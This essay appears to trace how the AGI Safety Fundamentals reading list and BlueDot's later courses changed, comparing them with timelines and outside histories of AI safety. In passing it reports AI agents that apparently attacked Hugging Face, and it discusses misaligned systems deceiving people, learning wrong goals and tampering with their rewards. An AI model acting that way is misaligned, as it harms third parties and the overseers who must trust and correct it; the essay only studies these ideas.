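In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a group that met to discuss a paper or a blog post. Newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and stopped coming. Experienced members also got little out of it, because they kept explaining the same basic ideas. That November Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at the university, and Ngo offered to put together a structured curriculum.

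They tried it out on ten people who led AI safety groups around the world. From January to March 2021, Ngo and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI, each guided five of them through seven weeks of readings. Ngo then revised the list, and Erwan opened a second round for the summer. He expected about 50 applications and received more than 200, though the organisers have since given the number as 268, 258 and 230. In October 2021 they described the latest round as having around 150 participants and 25 facilitators, who lead the discussions. Erwan later counted 168 participants and 28 facilitators.

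One of the organisers later recalled that, before the course, the usual advice to newcomers was to read everything on the Alignment Forum or to talk to researchers. A reader objected that MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had all offered public reading guides since at least 2017. The organiser hadn't known about two of these guides, which suggests they weren't well known.

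Ngo's reading list went beyond what everyone in the field had already read. Fifteen facilitators answered a survey after the summer round. They knew the subject well enough to lead discussions, but on average they had read only 68 percent of the core readings (the ones everybody has to read) before the round began. The list may have done more to create a shared set of texts than to record an existing one.

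### What fits into two hours a week

Ngo asked participants to set aside about two hours a week for the core readings and one exercise. The organisers grouped people with similar backgrounds, but the material had to suit both experienced programmers and people who had never trained a neural network. Roughly the first half of the course explained why people worry about AGI, and the second half covered proposed solutions.

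The time limit rules out a lot. Ngo thought a conversation between the podcaster Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky was probably the best single introduction to the risk, but the transcript takes 110 minutes to read, so he made it an optional further reading. In the archived version of the curriculum, from 2022, he assigned 14 core texts only in part. The oldest is a 2012 paper by Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser on a possible intelligence explosion, of which participants read six pages. The paper's list of early ideas supplied many rows of the AI safety timeline.

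Because participants had mixed backgrounds, Ngo often assigned a blog post about a piece of technical research instead of the paper itself. He did this at least eight times. In week 1, a half-hour post by Holden Karnofsky similarly stands in for Ajeya Cotra's long 2020 report, in which she estimated when AI might transform the world. The report isn't listed even as further reading. In early 2023 the organisers replaced Karnofsky's 2021 summary with a 2022 one by the blogger Scott Alexander. A participant who went by the dates on the list would think Cotra made her estimate in 2021 or 2022, depending on the edition.

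Putting the arguments before the methods has a weaker effect. Arguments about superintelligence go out of date more slowly than training methods, and the only two core readings from before 2015, the 2012 paper and a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, are both in the early weeks. But deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had become far more important since those texts appeared. Ngo wanted to connect the arguments to it, so he added newer restatements, including two of his own.

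### Counting the core readings of 2022

The archived version has seven weeks of assigned texts, after an optional introduction to machine learning.

| Week | Topic | Core readings | Oldest | Median year | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | 5 | 2015 | 2020 | 75 |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment | 4 | 2014 | 2021 | 90 |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | 5 | 2012 | 2020 | 100 |
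| 4 | Learning from humans | 6 | 2015 | 2021–22 | 70, plus one full paper |
| 5 | Decomposing tasks | 5 | 2018 | 2019 | 110 |
| 6 | Interpretability | 5 | 2017 | 2021 | 95 |
| 7 | Agent foundations, governance, careers | 7 | 2016 | 2020 | 105–110 |

The 14 readings in weeks 1 to 3 date from 2012 to 2022, with a median of 2020. Two of them are different selections from Ngo's own *AGI safety from first principles*, which he assigned in separate weeks. The later weeks bring the total to 37, though nobody has to read them all, because participants choose one of three short posts in week 7. The median is still 2020, and 23 of the 37 readings date from 2020 or later, so most were no more than two years old.

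The further readings start slightly earlier, with Robin Hanson's 2000 paper on economic growth. None of them is by Wiener, Good or anyone else in the early rows of the AI safety timeline. A newcomer could complete the course and its optional readings without learning that people discussed the problem in the twentieth century.

About 25 of the core readings are posts on forums, blogs and other websites, including at least nine from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum. Another eight are papers, three are talks or lectures, and one is a book chapter. That chapter, by Bostrom, is the only part of a book that Ngo assigned for its own sake, so books have a much smaller place in the course than in the timelines, where *Superintelligence* is a landmark.

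Of the 37 readings, 18 had a first author at an AI company at the time, including 12 at OpenAI. Another 11 had a first author at a university, 5 at MIRI and 3 at other nonprofits. Ngo was working at OpenAI by then, according to *You can now listen to the AI Safety Fundamentals courses*, an announcement of audio versions. That may have influenced his choices, but OpenAI had also done much of the research on training models with human feedback, so a compiler at a university would probably have assigned many of the same texts.

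The list also favours particular people. Ngo names Paul Christiano as an author of six core readings and himself as an author of four. Christiano also co-wrote at least one more, a paper on debate between AI systems that Ngo lists under "Irving et al." One of Christiano's core readings is a talk that divides alignment research into branches. Ngo used two of these branches to introduce weeks 4 and 5, so participants learned Christiano's way of dividing up the field along with his work. Yudkowsky has no core readings but several further readings, including his 2022 essay on why he expects AI to kill everyone, which Ngo listed next to Christiano's reply. Participants who went on to a more advanced course had to read both texts, which are at the top of the list in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* for that course.

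### Texts that moved, stayed or disappeared

Reynolds (2023), a facilitator, gives the full reading list for early 2023 in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* and marks his own additions. *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025) is an unsigned, unofficial list that reuses many AGISF texts. It shows which readings another compiler still found useful.

| Text or topic | 2021 | 2022 | Early 2023 | Spring 2025 list |
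|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues (2019) | Core | Further reading | Not listed | Not listed |
| Chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) | Core | Core | Core | Not listed |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) | Core | Core | Core | Not listed |
| "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) | Core | Core | Optional | Not listed |
| Learning from human preferences (2017) | Core | Core | Core | Core |
| Agent foundations | Part of week 6 | Part of week 7 | Alternative to governance | Not listed |

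"Risks from Learned Optimization", by Hubinger and colleagues, introduced the problem of *inner alignment*, in which a system trained with the right rewards may still learn the wrong goal. Ngo assigned excerpts from it for two different weeks in 2021. In 2022 he replaced them with a paper published that year by Lauro Langosco and colleagues and a post by Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley. Ngo estimated that the excerpts take 85 minutes to read and the replacements take 40.

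Time was probably not the only reason for the change, though the curriculum contains no explanation for it. After the summer round of 2021, participants often said they were still confused about inner alignment, and a few found the readings too abstract and wanted more about current machine learning. Langosco's paper describes an experiment in which researchers trained agents to run through a video game to a coin at the far end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran to the end. A beginner can picture that more easily than Hubinger's theoretical argument.

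Bostrom's chapter was harder to replace because it explains instrumental convergence in a 25-minute read to people who know nothing about machine learning. A formal treatment by Alex Turner and colleagues was also available by 2022, but Ngo kept that treatment as a further reading, and Reynolds lists it for 2023 as a text for people with more technical knowledge. The Spring 2025 list no longer includes Bostrom's chapter, but its introduction to week 2 still explains, without crediting anyone, that systems with goals could pursue subgoals such as seeking power.

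Agent foundations is research, pursued mainly at MIRI, toward a mathematical theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, the 2021 announcement, put it in a week called "Other paradigms for safety work", along with interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In 2022 interpretability had its own week, and agent foundations moved to the last week, where 25 to 30 minutes of reading on it came before the texts on governance and careers. Ngo explained that agent foundations was less closely connected to existing systems and that people disagreed about its relevance to deep learning.

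In early 2023 each group could choose between governance, the default, and agent foundations, which had about 100 minutes of reading. Reynolds would have preferred governance, but his group chose agent foundations. The change gave some participants much more of MIRI's research than before and others none. BlueDot Impact's archived outline, *AI Alignment (2023)*, has a separate unit for each topic.

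The outline that BlueDot Impact published for its 2024 alignment course has no unit on agent foundations. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, BlueDot covered the topic in a separate post about three research areas that the October 2024 course left out. One person who wanted to create a course on such theoretical work still found the omission reasonable, because slow theoretical research mattered less if powerful AI was coming soon, and many beginners would have wondered why they had to study it.

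These revisions change what a newcomer learns about MIRI, the field's oldest institute. In 2021 the course presented MIRI's mathematics as a rival approach with its own readings. By 2024 a participant could finish the course without hearing what MIRI had spent years working on. This could happen without any compiler judging MIRI's past, since they only had to decide what a beginner could use.

The readings also got newer with each list, so the typical one was about two years old in all three. In early 2023, the first three weeks had 24 texts, some meant only for people with more machine learning experience, and the median year was 2021. The first three weeks of the Spring 2025 list have 16 core texts, with a median between 2022 and 2023. The oldest core text in that whole list is the 2017 post on learning from human preferences, which describes a paper that has no row in the AI safety timeline.

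### BlueDot's courses since 2024

The 2024 alignment course opened with a unit called "AI and the years ahead". The next units explained what alignment was and how human feedback gets today's AI systems to mostly do what people want. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) reported that participants generally liked the materials very much. He wrote the review to help improve the next version, so the designers were judging texts by how well they worked in the course, and a text's historical importance would help it only if participants also found it clear.

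BlueDot later divided the subject among several courses. By February 2026 it had four, according to Landes (2026) in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*: AGI strategy, technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Most people start with the strategy course, which takes 25 hours. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* describes it as a way to form an opinion about which threats matter and find concrete next steps. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* takes another 30 hours and covers human feedback, interpretability, tests of dangerous abilities, oversight of systems that people can't easily check, and *AI control*, meaning safeguards that should work even if a model is trying to cause harm. In 2022 Ngo assigned 50 minutes of reading on governance, which now has its own course of around 40 hours, BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*.

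BlueDot Impact's shorter course, *Future of AI*, begins with what AI can do today, whereas the AI safety timeline begins with the seventeenth-century legend of a golem. Both openings suit their readers. Someone deciding whether to change careers will find the current state of the technology more useful than old legends.

The strategy course changed between March and September 2026. In March its first unit was called "Racing to a Better Future". It included a ten-minute lesson called "The characters", and participants could choose among threats such as gradual disempowerment and the collapse of critical infrastructure. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* shows that a lesson on how to steer the race assigned three recent texts about competition and AI companies. By September the unit was called "The Race to AGI", the lesson on the characters was gone, and the named threats were now loss of control, authoritarianism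 and biological misuse.

BlueDot Impact had also added a lesson on responding to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI acknowledged in an August 2026 technical report that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July. The course covered the event within about two months, while the compilers of the AI safety timeline took about a year to add most of the events of 2023. When new groups are always starting a course, its designers have a reason to keep it current. They also have a reason to delete the lesson when something more urgent happens, whereas the compilers of a timeline rarely delete a row.

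BlueDot Impact is open about choosing topics for their usefulness. Its *Course portfolio vision* says the courses depend on the specialists it hires and on the field's "most pressing needs". Each specialist is supposed to find out what is blocking progress, recruit and train people to deal with it, and place them in jobs. An old text can stay on the reading list only if it helps people do that work.

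### Kuhn on textbooks

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that textbooks hide scientific revolutions. He defined a revolution as the replacement of one *paradigm*, a shared set of problems, methods and model solutions, by another. Each revolution requires new textbooks, which mention earlier scientists only where their work seems to contribute to the problems that students now learn to solve. Students conclude that scientists have always worked on these problems and reached the present state of knowledge by adding one discovery to another.

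One of Kuhn's examples was Newton, who wrote that Galileo had discovered that the constant force of gravity produces a motion proportional to the square of the time. Galileo's theorem amounts to this when translated into Newton's concepts, but Galileo rarely mentioned forces, and a uniform gravitational force played no part in his account of falling bodies. Newton credited Galileo with answering a question he hadn't asked, which made a change in the questions look like progress on a single question.

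Ngo's revisions did something similar on a small scale. In 2021 he wrote that Hubinger and colleagues argue that "even an agent trained on the 'right' reward function might acquire undesirable goals". In 2022 he used the same words to describe what Langosco and colleagues argue. He likewise cited Hubinger and colleagues in 2021, but Steinhardt in 2022, for the idea that misaligned systems would deceive people. None of these sentences is false, since the later authors did argue these things. But somebody who joined in 2022 and read only the core texts would credit the ideas to the wrong people and date them three years too late.

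The terms changed as well. In 2021 Ngo called the two main problems outer and inner alignment. In 2022 he called them reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization, with the older terms in brackets, and the unit titles for 2023 contain only the new ones. In 2021 he presented the 2017 work on human preferences as an example of "reward modelling", and a year later as an example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the name under which the method became famous. The label for a project on summarising books changed from recursive reward modelling to recursive task decomposition. There were good reasons for each new label, but together they make older research look as if it had always belonged under the current headings.

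In other respects AGISF doesn't fit Kuhn's description. His typical science student learns from textbooks until late in graduate school and rarely reads the original research. AGISF participants read Bostrom's own chapter and Christiano's own essays, each listed with its author and year. Ngo also labelled Hubinger's paper as the original presentation of the inner alignment problem, although only people who looked through the further readings would notice. He asked the groups to discuss whether it was reasonable to frame most of the readings in terms of deep learning, and how far a future "paradigm shift" would undermine them, which he would not have done if he wanted to hide a revolution.

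The course has since become more like a textbook. The first reading in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, from the 2024 version, is "What is AI alignment?", an explanation Jones wrote for the course. The organisers had often found that no paper explained a concept in the way they needed, so they wrote the explanation themselves.

Summaries of the course can leave out the authors. Reynolds wanted to condense 30 hours of reading and discussion into 30 minutes. His text on week 4 appears under the word "ChatGPT" and was presumably written by it. It is introduced as covering "five recent papers", but it describes six and names none of the researchers. Presented this way, the material looks like established results with no particular authors.

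### Why a course might need some history after all

An organiser could fairly reply to Kuhn that AGISF is not a history course. Medical students don't read Galen, even though doctors relied on his anatomy for more than a thousand years, and this omission doesn't harm their patients. Kuhn himself thought that textbooks trained scientists effectively, partly because they left out the historical detours. Every hour that participants spent on Wiener would leave them an hour less for methods that researchers use now.

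But AGISF's weekly readings mainly teach participants which problems exist, how serious they are and which research might solve them, rather than practical skills. Ngo wrote that the curriculum didn't aim to teach programming or machine learning, and AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course* tells people who want such skills to look elsewhere. The organisers also wanted to help people decide whether to work in the field. Whether the field's earlier predictions came true is relevant to all of these judgments.

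The replacement of Hubinger's paper is a good example. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues argued that a system could learn the wrong goal even with the right rewards. Langosco and colleagues later trained agents that did so. Read in that order, the experiment counts in favour of the argument, at least a little, because the argument came first. A participant who reads only the experiment can't tell whether the theorists predicted the result or explained it afterwards. A note of two sentences beside the newer reading would be enough:

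> Hubinger and colleagues described this problem in 2019. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents that showed it in simple games.

Reading lists also drop approaches that disappointed. In 2021 Ngo assigned work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do, and on a cooperative variant in which the person helps the system learn. In 2022 the cooperative variant became a further reading. Ngo noted that the theoretical case for using these methods on tasks that people can't evaluate depended on implausibly accurate models of human rationality. The Spring 2025 list mentions neither method. A newcomer who sees only the approaches that survived will overestimate how often research succeeds, and might spend months on an idea that others have already tried.

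### What is lost when a new version replaces an old one

Ngo's 2022 curriculum is still online, with a notice that it is obsolete and kept only for reference. BlueDot labels its 2023 course as old and recommends it only to people who had already started it. Keeping old courses available and labelling them is good practice, because anyone can compare the two lists to see which texts moved.

Smaller changes are harder to trace. When Ngo announced the curriculum in 2021, he said he would keep updating it until shortly before the next round, so the version participants used in January 2022 may differ from the one he announced. In *Template Session Plans* (2024), BlueDot's staff told facilitators to copy the discussion activities just before each meeting, because staff often improved the activities while the course was running. Two groups studying the same unit a few weeks apart could therefore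 do different exercises. The June 2024 plans go straight from the oversight of advanced systems to interpretability, but another outline from that year puts a unit on robustness, unlearning and control between them.

BlueDot's current pages also omit most of the course's history. BlueDot credits Ngo with the original design on its page for the old 2023 course, but its pages for the strategy and technical courses don't mention him. It counts the people it has trained "since 2022", the year after the course began in Cambridge. The strategy and technical courses are new, so leaving Ngo out doesn't deny him credit. But a participant who wanted to know why a course on AI safety has weekly groups, a facilitator and a short reading list would have to find an old page.

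BlueDot lets anyone reuse its materials, so other groups preserve some of what it replaces. In autumn 2025 a Toronto group, TAISI, used what it called "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's alignment curriculum and kept the units on robustness and technical governance. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, still uses the older name for its own course, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), although the course has a different set of topics and participants do all their reading at the meetings.

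Such copies also introduce mistakes. Reynolds's list records in detail what people read in early 2023, with an author and year for nearly every text. But it dates Christiano's essay "The easy goal inference problem is still hard" to 2018, the year it appeared on the Alignment Forum. Ngo's archived curriculum has the correct year, 2015.

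## Comparing the works with each other and with outside histories

A fairer way to check whether the works agree about the field's past is to start with a list of events drawn up before reading them, then count the events each work omits as well as those it includes. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* may appear in a timeline, two wikis and a course, and a reader could easily mistake that overlap for general agreement.

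### A test with twelve milestones

To compare the works, an insider and an outsider each name six milestones before opening any of them. A third person looks for each milestone in every work, notes the date of each copy because the pages change, and follows the footnotes so that two works with the same source count only once. The answers need more detail than yes or no, because a course may teach an idea without assigning the text it came from.

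An insider would probably name Good on the intelligence explosion, Omohundro's paper on AI drives, *Superintelligence*, "Concrete Problems", Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI as a global risk and the 2017 paper on human preferences. An outsider might prefer Wiener and machine ethics. They might also add safety engineering, which tries to keep aircraft and power stations from failing, and adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a neural network to make mistakes.

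The outsider's last two choices are papers that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru co-wrote. In "Gender Shades" (2018), she and Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. In "Stochastic Parrots" (2021), she and her co-authors warned that ever larger language models would pick up the prejudices in their training data and produce fluent text that readers mistake for a sign of understanding.

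The table compares the AI safety timeline on Timelines Wiki with the core readings for the first three weeks of Ngo's 2022 course, the weeks devoted to arguing that there is a problem to solve. The comparison only illustrates the method, because the timeline's gaps were already known when the milestones in the table were chosen.

| Year | Milestone | Likely proposer | AI safety timeline, May 2026 | AGISF 2022, weeks 1–3 |
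|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Wiener on automation | Outsider | Row | No |
| 1965 | Good on the intelligence explosion | Insider | Row | Idea only |
| 2005 | Symposium on machine ethics | Outsider | Row | No |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk | Insider | Row | No |
| 2008 | Omohundro on AI drives | Insider | Row | Idea only |
| 2013 | Adversarial examples | Outsider | Mention in a row on grants | No |
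| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Insider | Row | One chapter |
| 2010s | Safety engineering for AI | Outsider | Mention in a row on a book | No |
| 2016 | "Concrete Problems" | Insider | Row | No |
| 2017 | Learning from human preferences | Insider | No | No, but assigned later |
| 2018 | "Gender Shades" | Outsider | No | No |
| 2021 | "Stochastic Parrots" | Outsider | No | No |

The timeline has rows for five of the insider's six milestones and two of the outsider's (four, counting passing mentions). Adversarial robustness appears only because Open Philanthropy funded three people who work on it. Safety engineering appears in a row on a 2015 book by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose approach the compilers contrast with machine ethics.

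The only clear agreement between the two works is on Bostrom. They differ mostly because the course is short and recent. Its oldest core reading dates from 2012, and five of the twelve milestones are older than that. Ngo also taught two of the older ideas through later authors, using Muehlhauser and Salamon for the intelligence explosion and Bostrom for the drives.

### How the choice of milestones can rig the result

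A single figure for agreement is easy to manipulate. Let *a* be the number of milestones that both works include, *b* and *c* the numbers that only one of them includes, and *d* the number that both leave out. There are two obvious measures:

simple agreement = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d)

shared inclusion = a / (a + b + c)

If passing mentions and ideas that appear without their original texts count as omissions, then a = 1, b = 6, c = 0 and d = 5. Simple agreement is 50 percent and shared inclusion is 14 percent. If they count as inclusions, then a = 3, b = 6, c = 0 and d = 3. Simple agreement is still 50 percent, but shared inclusion rises to 33 percent.

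If someone adds 88 events that neither compiler would record, such as football results, simple agreement rises to 94 percent while shared inclusion stays the same. Shared inclusion is therefore the better measure, but a biased list can still distort it. Someone who picked only Good, Omohundro and Bostrom, and counted ideas without their texts, would find perfect agreement. Someone who used only the outsider's six milestones would find a shared inclusion of zero.

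The wording of a milestone also affects the result. The timeline mentions "safety engineering" but not *Engineering a Safer World*, a standard book on the subject by Nancy Leveson. A hostile tester could choose narrow milestones for the tradition they expect to be missing and broad ones for the tradition they expect to find. Some of the coding also requires judgment. In week 2 Ngo assigned a post on systems that satisfy the letter of their instructions in unintended ways. That is close to one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems", so a generous coder could write "idea only" there and raise shared inclusion from 33 to 44 percent.

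It is therefore best to report agreements and disagreements separately and to name the items in each. The timeline and the course both include Bostrom and leave out Gebru's papers. Six milestones have a row in the timeline but no assigned text in the course's first three weeks. In the later weeks, Ngo assigned the preferences paper, which the timeline doesn't include.

In a forum wiki, only a mention in the text of a definition should count as an inclusion, because a forum with thousands of posts will have mentioned nearly everything somewhere. By that rule, LessWrong's entry on instrumental convergence includes Omohundro. But this inclusion wouldn't be independent of the timeline's, because the timeline's row on his paper cites "Basic AI drives", an entry in LessWrong's old wiki.

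Two textbooks would make good additional columns. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has a chapter on safety engineering and another on machine ethics, so an insider's textbook can give whole chapters to two of the outsider's milestones. The AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, is organized by topic, including capabilities, risks and governance. A tester should check the bibliographies as well as the chapter titles, because a chapter on machine ethics could leave out the 2005 symposium and everyone who spoke at it.

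### An account that begins with eugenics

The best-known history by outsiders is *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which Gebru and Torres published in *First Monday* in April 2024. Émile Torres is a philosopher who used to be a *longtermist*, someone who thinks our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence soon, and cosmists, much like extropians, hope to settle space and create new kinds of minds.

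In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the effort to build AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think the eugenicists' racism, classism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread among people who want to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. They want researchers to abandon the pursuit of an all-purpose system and work on systems with defined tasks, for which people can develop safety procedures. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, they distinguish two waves of eugenics.

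Their history starts with eugenics, and the subject was there early. They coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series called "Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century: New Names, Old Ideas", according to Truthdig's transcript of an event with both authors, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Opening a history with eugenics affects how readers see everything after it, just as opening one with a golem does.

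The subject is also slightly different. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, describes the question on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and what motivates the people who pursue it. That is a history of the wish to build AGI, whereas the insiders' works are mostly about the fear of it. The two overlap because some people, including the founders of the Singularity Institute, had both.

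In this ancestry, the link between AI safety and transhumanism is strong, as both Muehlhauser and the AI safety timeline acknowledge. The link between transhumanism and eugenics is weaker and partly biographical. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leading British eugenicist. But the extropians' use of the same word in the 1990s doesn't show that they took their ideas from him.

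Skinner's objection to precursors applies here too, since critics can assign insiders an embarrassing ancestor as easily as insiders can claim a flattering one.

### Replies to the argument from ancestry

*Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, objects to the inference itself. According to the post, the political philosopher John Rawls also supported eugenics, but hardly anyone would reject all of his ideas, and every idea that stems from them, for that reason. Doing so would commit the *genetic fallacy* of judging a belief by where it came from. The post also calls for judging each belief separately. For example, the case for giving money to fight malaria isn't weaker because effective altruism shares an acronym with transhumanism.

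This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that eugenic ancestry makes the worry about AI false, but a weaker one to Gebru and Torres, who also claim that the old prejudices persist today and that AI systems harm people now. Evidence about the present could support both claims even if transhumanism had no eugenic ancestry, and the ancestry can't establish them. A reader who accepts all of that ancestry still has to find out what people in the field currently believe.

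Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, instead addresses the grouping of several ideologies under one label. Brennan grants that the label can help confused outsiders, because many arguments in Silicon Valley depend on unstated assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay costs lives, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

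Brennan complains that Torres treats people who share these assumptions as if they shared a creed. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI but reject transhumanism, and Brennan says this is not uncommon. Gebru and Torres say the discriminatory attitudes are "widespread". Both claims could be true. A survey that asked people in the field about each of the seven beliefs separately would be more useful than another essay on either side.

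Brennan also thinks that much of what Torres dislikes is ordinary moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments that hardly anybody acts on. An insider commenting on the EA Forum post *conspiracy theories left futurism and the attack on tescreal* partly agrees with the critics on this point. The commenter says that Torres and Gebru sometimes make false or misleading claims, but considers it a real problem if the best theories for weighing up future people seem to justify atrocities in imagined cases and unacceptable risks in reality. The commenter would rather see people work on that problem than get upset about unfair press.

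### An account that begins with engineering

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, wanted to counter the impression that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They worried that this impression excludes researchers who work on safety for other reasons, and that it could lead people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures in general. Like Gebru and Torres, they trace the field's ancestry, but they trace it to aircraft safety, drug safety and computer security.

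They based their case on a systematic review. On November 1, 2023, they searched two large indexes of academic literature, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords matched three groups of terms at once:

(AI or machine learning) AND (safe\* OR robust\* OR align\*) AND (a term for some stage in a system's life, such as design, training, operation or deletion)

The asterisk stands for any ending, so "safe\*" also finds "safety". The search found 2,666 papers after duplicates were removed. Another 117 came from *snowballing*, or following references outward from a few starting texts, here eleven influential papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give the need for safe AI as a motivation, or applied only to one narrow field. That left 383, about one in seven.

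They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where systems fail because their data contain errors or unusual cases. The second was a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing what happens inside a neural network, and the third was systems built to the wrong requirements. The least common was undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own rewards. The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in this group.

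Existential risk is a small part of the work on AI safety in peer-reviewed journals and conference papers. This would surprise a newcomer who had read only the AI safety timeline, as would the amount of work on adversarial attacks, one of the four clusters that the reviewers found in the papers' vocabulary.

However, the search terms largely determined how broad the field would look. A paper on training a classifier with mislabelled images can match all three groups through the words "machine learning", "robust" and "model", even if its authors never thought of themselves as working on AI safety. The rule about motivation should remove some of these papers, but two reviewers had to decide what counted as a clear need for safe AI. They also added their own keywords to each paper, and they acknowledge that this introduces some bias, though they think it is small.

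Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, so it couldn't find forum posts such as Christiano's "What failure looks like", which has a row in the timeline and was a core reading in the course. They acknowledge these exclusions and ask readers to interpret the results with caution. They also say they don't want to diminish the importance of existential risk, which Kasirzadeh has written about herself. Their figures still show that a great deal of published safety research deals with ordinary failures, but its share of all safety research would depend on how someone counted the forum posts.

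The paper's historical claim has weaker support than its count. It describes AI safety as a natural extension of older safety practices because the work "mirrors" them, as research on robust classifiers resembles reliability engineering. As with Sinick's comparison of Wiener with Yudkowsky, the resemblance doesn't show that one came from the other. In one case the paper goes further and says that the formal verification of AI systems has roots in the verification of software and hardware. Showing the same for the other cases would require evidence of what AI researchers had read or where they had trained.

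The number of papers in their sample grows from 2016, and they assume this is partly because deep learning spread. An insider would point out that 2016 was also the year "Concrete Problems" appeared and Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority. A graph of papers per year can't show how much each of these contributed.

The review also overlaps with the insiders' reading more than its title suggests. Its eleven starting texts include "Concrete Problems", the paper Ngo assigned on debate between AI systems, and a paper on human values by Hendrycks and colleagues. The papers chosen to represent each type of risk include one on training language models with human feedback. On this point, the outsiders' review matches the insiders' course and differs from the insiders' timeline.

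### Three kinds of omission

Each of these works omits something that another includes. A reader should find out which of three kinds an omission is before calling it bias.

A work may omit an event because it is *outside the stated scope*. The review leaves out LessWrong for this reason, and it states and explains the exclusion. Readers can still object that the scope is badly drawn, but not that the omission was concealed.

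Other events are *within the scope but missed*. The clearest example is the timeline's omission of the 2023 statement on extinction, which insiders organised and would have been glad to see included. An omission that hurts the compilers' own side is good evidence of ordinary forgetfulness, and a reason not to assume that hostility explains omissions that hurt someone else.

An event that is *within the scope but unwelcome* is one the compilers knew about and left out because it embarrassed them or contradicted their story. Accusing them of this requires evidence of what they did, such as a deleted row, a rejected suggestion on a talk page, or a rule they apply only to their critics. A less direct method is to collect events that were equally easy to find, sort them into welcome and unwelcome, and check whether the unwelcome ones are missing more often.

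It is unclear whether "Gender Shades" and "Stochastic Parrots" even fall within the scope of the AI safety timeline. The timeline opens by defining the field as one that tries to reduce "risks from artificial intelligence". A program that misjudges darker-skinned women is such a risk, so both papers belong by this definition. But the definition's two footnotes point to Christiano and Yudkowsky, and the rows mostly follow their narrower interest in what powerful future systems might do. The rule that texts since 2000 should be notable or influential doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't specify in which communities.

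Some outsiders might not want to be included. Emily Bender, the first author of "Stochastic Parrots", published a 2023 essay titled "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". Merging the two literatures into one timeline would mean taking a position on whether they were ever one field.

### Is the AI safety timeline one-sided?

The charge is easy to overstate, since whoever compiled the timeline was evidently not trying to hide dissent. Besides its rows on machine ethics, the timeline has rows for the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's essay "The Myth of AI" (2014), an article in which the AI researcher Oren Etzioni attacked *Superintelligence* (2016), Robin Hanson's doubts about extinction (2023) and AI Optimists, a website with arguments that AI will be easy to control (2023).

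Even when a critic has a row, though, it may not explain the criticism. The compilers name 18 people who responded to Lanier but don't say what he argued. The only response they follow up is Stuart Russell's, which somebody had discussed on LessWrong. Lanier argued in part that talk of intelligent machines hides the people whose work the machines use, such as the translators whose texts train translation software, a concern close to Gebru's. In the row on Etzioni, the compilers mention his survey of AI researchers without giving the result, then quote from the reply by Dafoe and Russell.

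Hanson does better, since the compilers quote his disappointment that so many people find extinction likely, "given how crazy far it seems from our prior experience". They then report a detailed rebuttal and commenters who doubted his scepticism. The compilers tend to record LessWrong's response to an argument, whoever started it, so insiders don't always get the last word. The entry on Yudkowsky's 2023 podcast ends with a point-by-point response from Quintin Pope, one of the two people behind AI Optimists.

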